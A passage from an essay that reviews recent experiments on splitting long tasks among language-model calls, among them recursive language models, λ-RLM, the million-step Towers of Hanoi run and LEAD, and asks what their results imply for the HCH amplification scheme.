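*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system that can return to its source at any time. The system stores a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The main model initially sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text and to call other models on them. The code can keep the other models' answers in variables without the main model having to read them all, so the variables work much like the pointers in strong HCH.

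The most relevant of their tests is OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 tasks. In each task, the model gets a long list of entries and must list every pair that meets some condition. The matching entries may be anywhere in the list, so the model has to consider nearly every pair. The F1 score falls when the model misses pairs or includes wrong ones, and a perfect answer scores 100.

| How the model works | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
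|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at once | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Summarises whenever its context fills up | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Writes code but can't call other models | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| Writes code, with one level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

The first row is surprising because the whole input fits in GPT-5's context, yet that was clearly not enough. The input has about 32,000 tokens, and GPT-5 can read 272,000.

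But the task depends less on reading entries together than it seems to. Suppose the entries are 1,000 questions from users, and the task is to list every pair in which both questions ask about a place. There are 499,500 possible pairs, but workers need to make only 1,000 judgements, one for each question, and a few lines of code can then list the pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of this kind, in which Qwen3-Coder used other models to classify the entries line by line. Without those calls, it had to rely on keywords.

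OOLONG-Pairs is good evidence that small pieces are enough when a short label captures all that matters about each piece. Finding a contradiction in a novel is harder, because there may be no such label that a worker could attach to each page separately.

The scores also combine several effects. More than half of GPT-5's improvement came from storing the text and writing code, without calling any other model. Some of the remaining difficulty is writing out a very long answer, which the code can assemble from parts. Deeper calls helped GPT-5 but not Qwen3-Coder, which often wrote code with syntax errors. When the copies it called also had to write code, they made the same kinds of errors.

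On some tasks, dividing the reading made no difference or lowered accuracy. One test has questions about a large collection of program files. Qwen3-Coder got 66% right when it wrote code without calling other models, and between 44% and 56% when it could call them. GPT-5 got 58% without calls and between 58% and 66% with them.

These systems also have much larger contexts than Christiano had in mind. A context of 272,000 tokens holds roughly 200,000 English words, which would take a person more than 13 hours to read. The models that GPT-5 called could each read about 500,000 characters. Even a node under high-bandwidth oversight would read less than GPT-5 can. The results provide almost no evidence about nodes limited to 27 or 100 bits.

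### Who decides how to split the task?

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made up of smaller ones that depend on each other's answers. They compared the model working alone, the recursive system, and the same system with hints about how to divide each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | Model alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with hints |
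|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system did much worse than the model alone until the researchers told it how to split the problems, and then it did slightly better. The same model did the work in each case, so the drop came from how it used the system, not from the difficulty of the pieces.

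Nodes in HCH have to find out how to divide a task themselves. An experiment in which people supply the divisions tests whether small pieces are enough once someone has found the right ones. This resembles the version of HCH in which designers write a manual in advance, but it doesn't show whether nodes could have written the manual.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes λ-RLM, a system that uses a short list of fixed operations based on the lambda calculus, a formal language in which every computation consists of applying functions. The operations split a text, apply the model to each part, filter the results, and combine them. A planner, rather than the model, chooses the number and size of the parts, and the model reads only parts that fit in its context.

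The fixed operations beat the original recursive system in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four types of task. The largest gain was 28.6 points, on OOLONG-Pairs. Weaker models benefited most on average, as we would expect if their main problem was writing code to manage the work.

The theory behind λ-RLM relies on two assumptions that are useful to spell out. The first is that a model becomes less accurate as its input grows. If K is the largest input the model can read, its accuracy on an input of length n is

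A(n) = A₀ρ^(n/K),

where A₀ is its best possible accuracy and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast accuracy falls. Suppose A₀ is 0.95 and ρ is 0.5. The model then gets a full-length input right 47.5% of the time. If we cut the input into four equal parts, it gets each part right about 80% of the time.

Whether splitting a task helps depends on how the parts combine. If the task is to label many entries and the score is the share of correct labels, splitting raises the score from 47.5% to 80%. But if the final answer is right only when all four parts are, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.80⁴, or about 41%, which is slightly worse than without splitting. The formula alone is a reason to use small contexts only if the task can tolerate some mistakes or the system can correct them.

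The second assumption is that a fixed rule can combine the partial answers. Such a rule exists for counting, sorting and listing pairs. For the mystery novel, the rule would have to work out the importance of the gardener's limp from summaries that don't mention it. Roy and colleagues are therefore studying tasks for which the hardest question about HCH, whether partial answers can be combined, already has a favourable answer.

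### When seeing less helps

A small context can also make a model learn a better method. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on the same worked solutions. One has everything written so far in its context, while the other solves each subproblem in isolation, as in weak HCH.

On problems like those in training, the isolated model needed fewer examples, but the full-context model caught up when it had enough data. When solutions were only modestly longer than those in training, the full-context model did very badly, while the isolated model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The recursive network in the Go test had a similar advantage on long proofs.

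This happens because a model that sees more has more opportunities to find a shortcut. Take the calculation add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Suppose that in every training example the final step added 0. A model that sees the whole calculation could learn to copy the previous result, which would be right until someone asked it to add 1. A model that sees only "add(6, 0)" can't copy the answer from an earlier part of the solution, because that part isn't in its context.

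Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger network, given the whole text, could identify which parts belong to the current subproblem and ignore the rest. Training may still produce a model that uses the shortcut, because the shortcut is simpler and fits the examples equally well.

This is one of the better arguments for small contexts because it concerns what a model learns, not only how much text it can hold. But the advantage depends on each subproblem containing everything relevant to its answer. Hiding the surrounding text removes a distraction from an arithmetic problem, but in the sentence about the shovel and the rake, it removes the only evidence of what "it" means.

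### A million moves without a mistake

The experiment with the most extreme division of work so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

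In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call. The model received the current position, chose one move, and wrote down the new position for the next call. The 20 disks can be arranged on three pegs in about 3.5 billion ways, so a position takes only 32 bits. That is close to the smaller of Christiano's limits, although the prompt also contains fixed instructions. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

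It needed a way to correct mistakes, because a model that is right 99% of the time will usually fail within a few hundred moves. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. It also threw out badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

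p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

When p is 0.99 and k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has about a one in three chance of being perfect. If k is 4, the chance rises to almost 99%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent.

The workers needed no shared understanding, since the best move depends only on the position and the rules. The position contains everything the next worker needs, unlike the "wide" state of a scientific project. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and they leave open how a system could discover good ways to divide a task for itself. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so the result is evidence that language models can carry out a long program reliably, but not that they can work out which program to run.

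### When every vote is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the same approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two equal groups of pieces face each other across one empty square and have to swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. The prompt explained the winning strategy, and each move was again a separate call.

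On most moves, the models almost never made a mistake. But on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more pieces on each side. Voting can't correct this, and more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 60%, the formula gives the right one a 23% chance of winning with k at 3, and less than 2% with k at 10.

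The proposed solution, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when the votes for a move differ. The model then plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. It discards plans that don't match what has already happened and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. Planning ahead can expose a move that leads to trouble a few moves later.

| Pieces on each side | One move per call | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
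|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The percentages are for o4-mini across 50 attempts. LEAD looks ahead only when the votes disagree, so it still accepts a wrong move if all the votes agree on it.

Every worker had all the information it needed, because the position fully determines the right move. A position takes about 28 bits to describe, since 13 pieces on each side can be arranged in about 280 million ways. The models made mistakes because some positions were hard for them. A node in HCH could ask subquestions, such as which pieces can legally jump, but these workers had to answer alone. The experiment is therefore evidence against single-step workers who vote, but less clearly against trees.

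Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tended to fail on different moves, so a mixed group might catch mistakes that copies of one model would all make. HCH's nodes are all copies of one person, so a vote among them wouldn't expose a mistake that the person makes consistently.

### Teams of agents with large contexts

Researchers at Google and MIT compared single AI agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), giving both similar amounts of computation. On financial analysis, where agents can investigate different questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each action changes what is possible next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The team members had to use part of their computation to tell each other what had changed, which a single agent didn't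 need to do.

These agents are much less restricted than nodes in HCH, so we can't infer from the comparison how small a context could be. Like the other experiments, though, it suggests that dividing work among a team helps when the parts are already separate and hurts when each part depends on an up-to-date view of the others.

A team of modern agents that completes a long research project is not a demonstration of HCH. Each agent may be able to read several books' worth of text, and it has usually learned the subject in training. It can also open files that the others have written, perhaps as many as it likes. The team's success is good evidence that organised groups of agents can do difficult work, but one agent might have understood all the essential parts of the problem.

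A more informative experiment would repeat such a project with smaller and smaller contexts and record when the results get worse. It would also have to let the agents choose how to divide the work, and include problems where the solution to one part is found in another part. No experiment in the table below meets all of these conditions.

| Study | What each worker could see | Did the task need shared understanding? | Result |
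|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's programming relay | All notes and code, for ten minutes | Yes, unless someone had left a self-contained job | 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Ought's argument steps | One step of an argument | Sometimes, when a step depended on the rest of the review | Exposed some false claims, but people often disagreed |
| OpenAI's book summaries | A passage or a few summaries, with a summary of earlier events | Yes, to connect distant events | About as good as a person's summary 5% of the time |
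| Zhang and colleagues, OOLONG-Pairs | Up to 272,000 tokens for the main model | Little, once each entry had a label | GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 to 76.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, long mathematics problems | Parts chosen by the main model | Yes, to find the right parts | 26.0% alone, 5.6% with recursion, 32.0% with recursion and hints |
| Roy and colleagues | A part that fits in the model's context | No, because fixed rules combined the answers | Better than the original recursive system in 29 of 36 comparisons |
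| Yang and colleagues, isolated subproblems | One subproblem and the answers to its parts | No | Little advantage on familiar problems, a large one on longer solutions |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One position (32 bits) and fixed instructions | No | More than a million moves without an error |
| Pushkin and Abbé, 13 pieces on each side | One position (28 bits) and fixed instructions | No, but some moves were hard | 0% with voting, 76% when the model could also plan ahead |
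| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | Large contexts and tools | Yes for planning, less for financial analysis | Teams 39% to 70% worse at planning, up to about 80% better at financial analysis |
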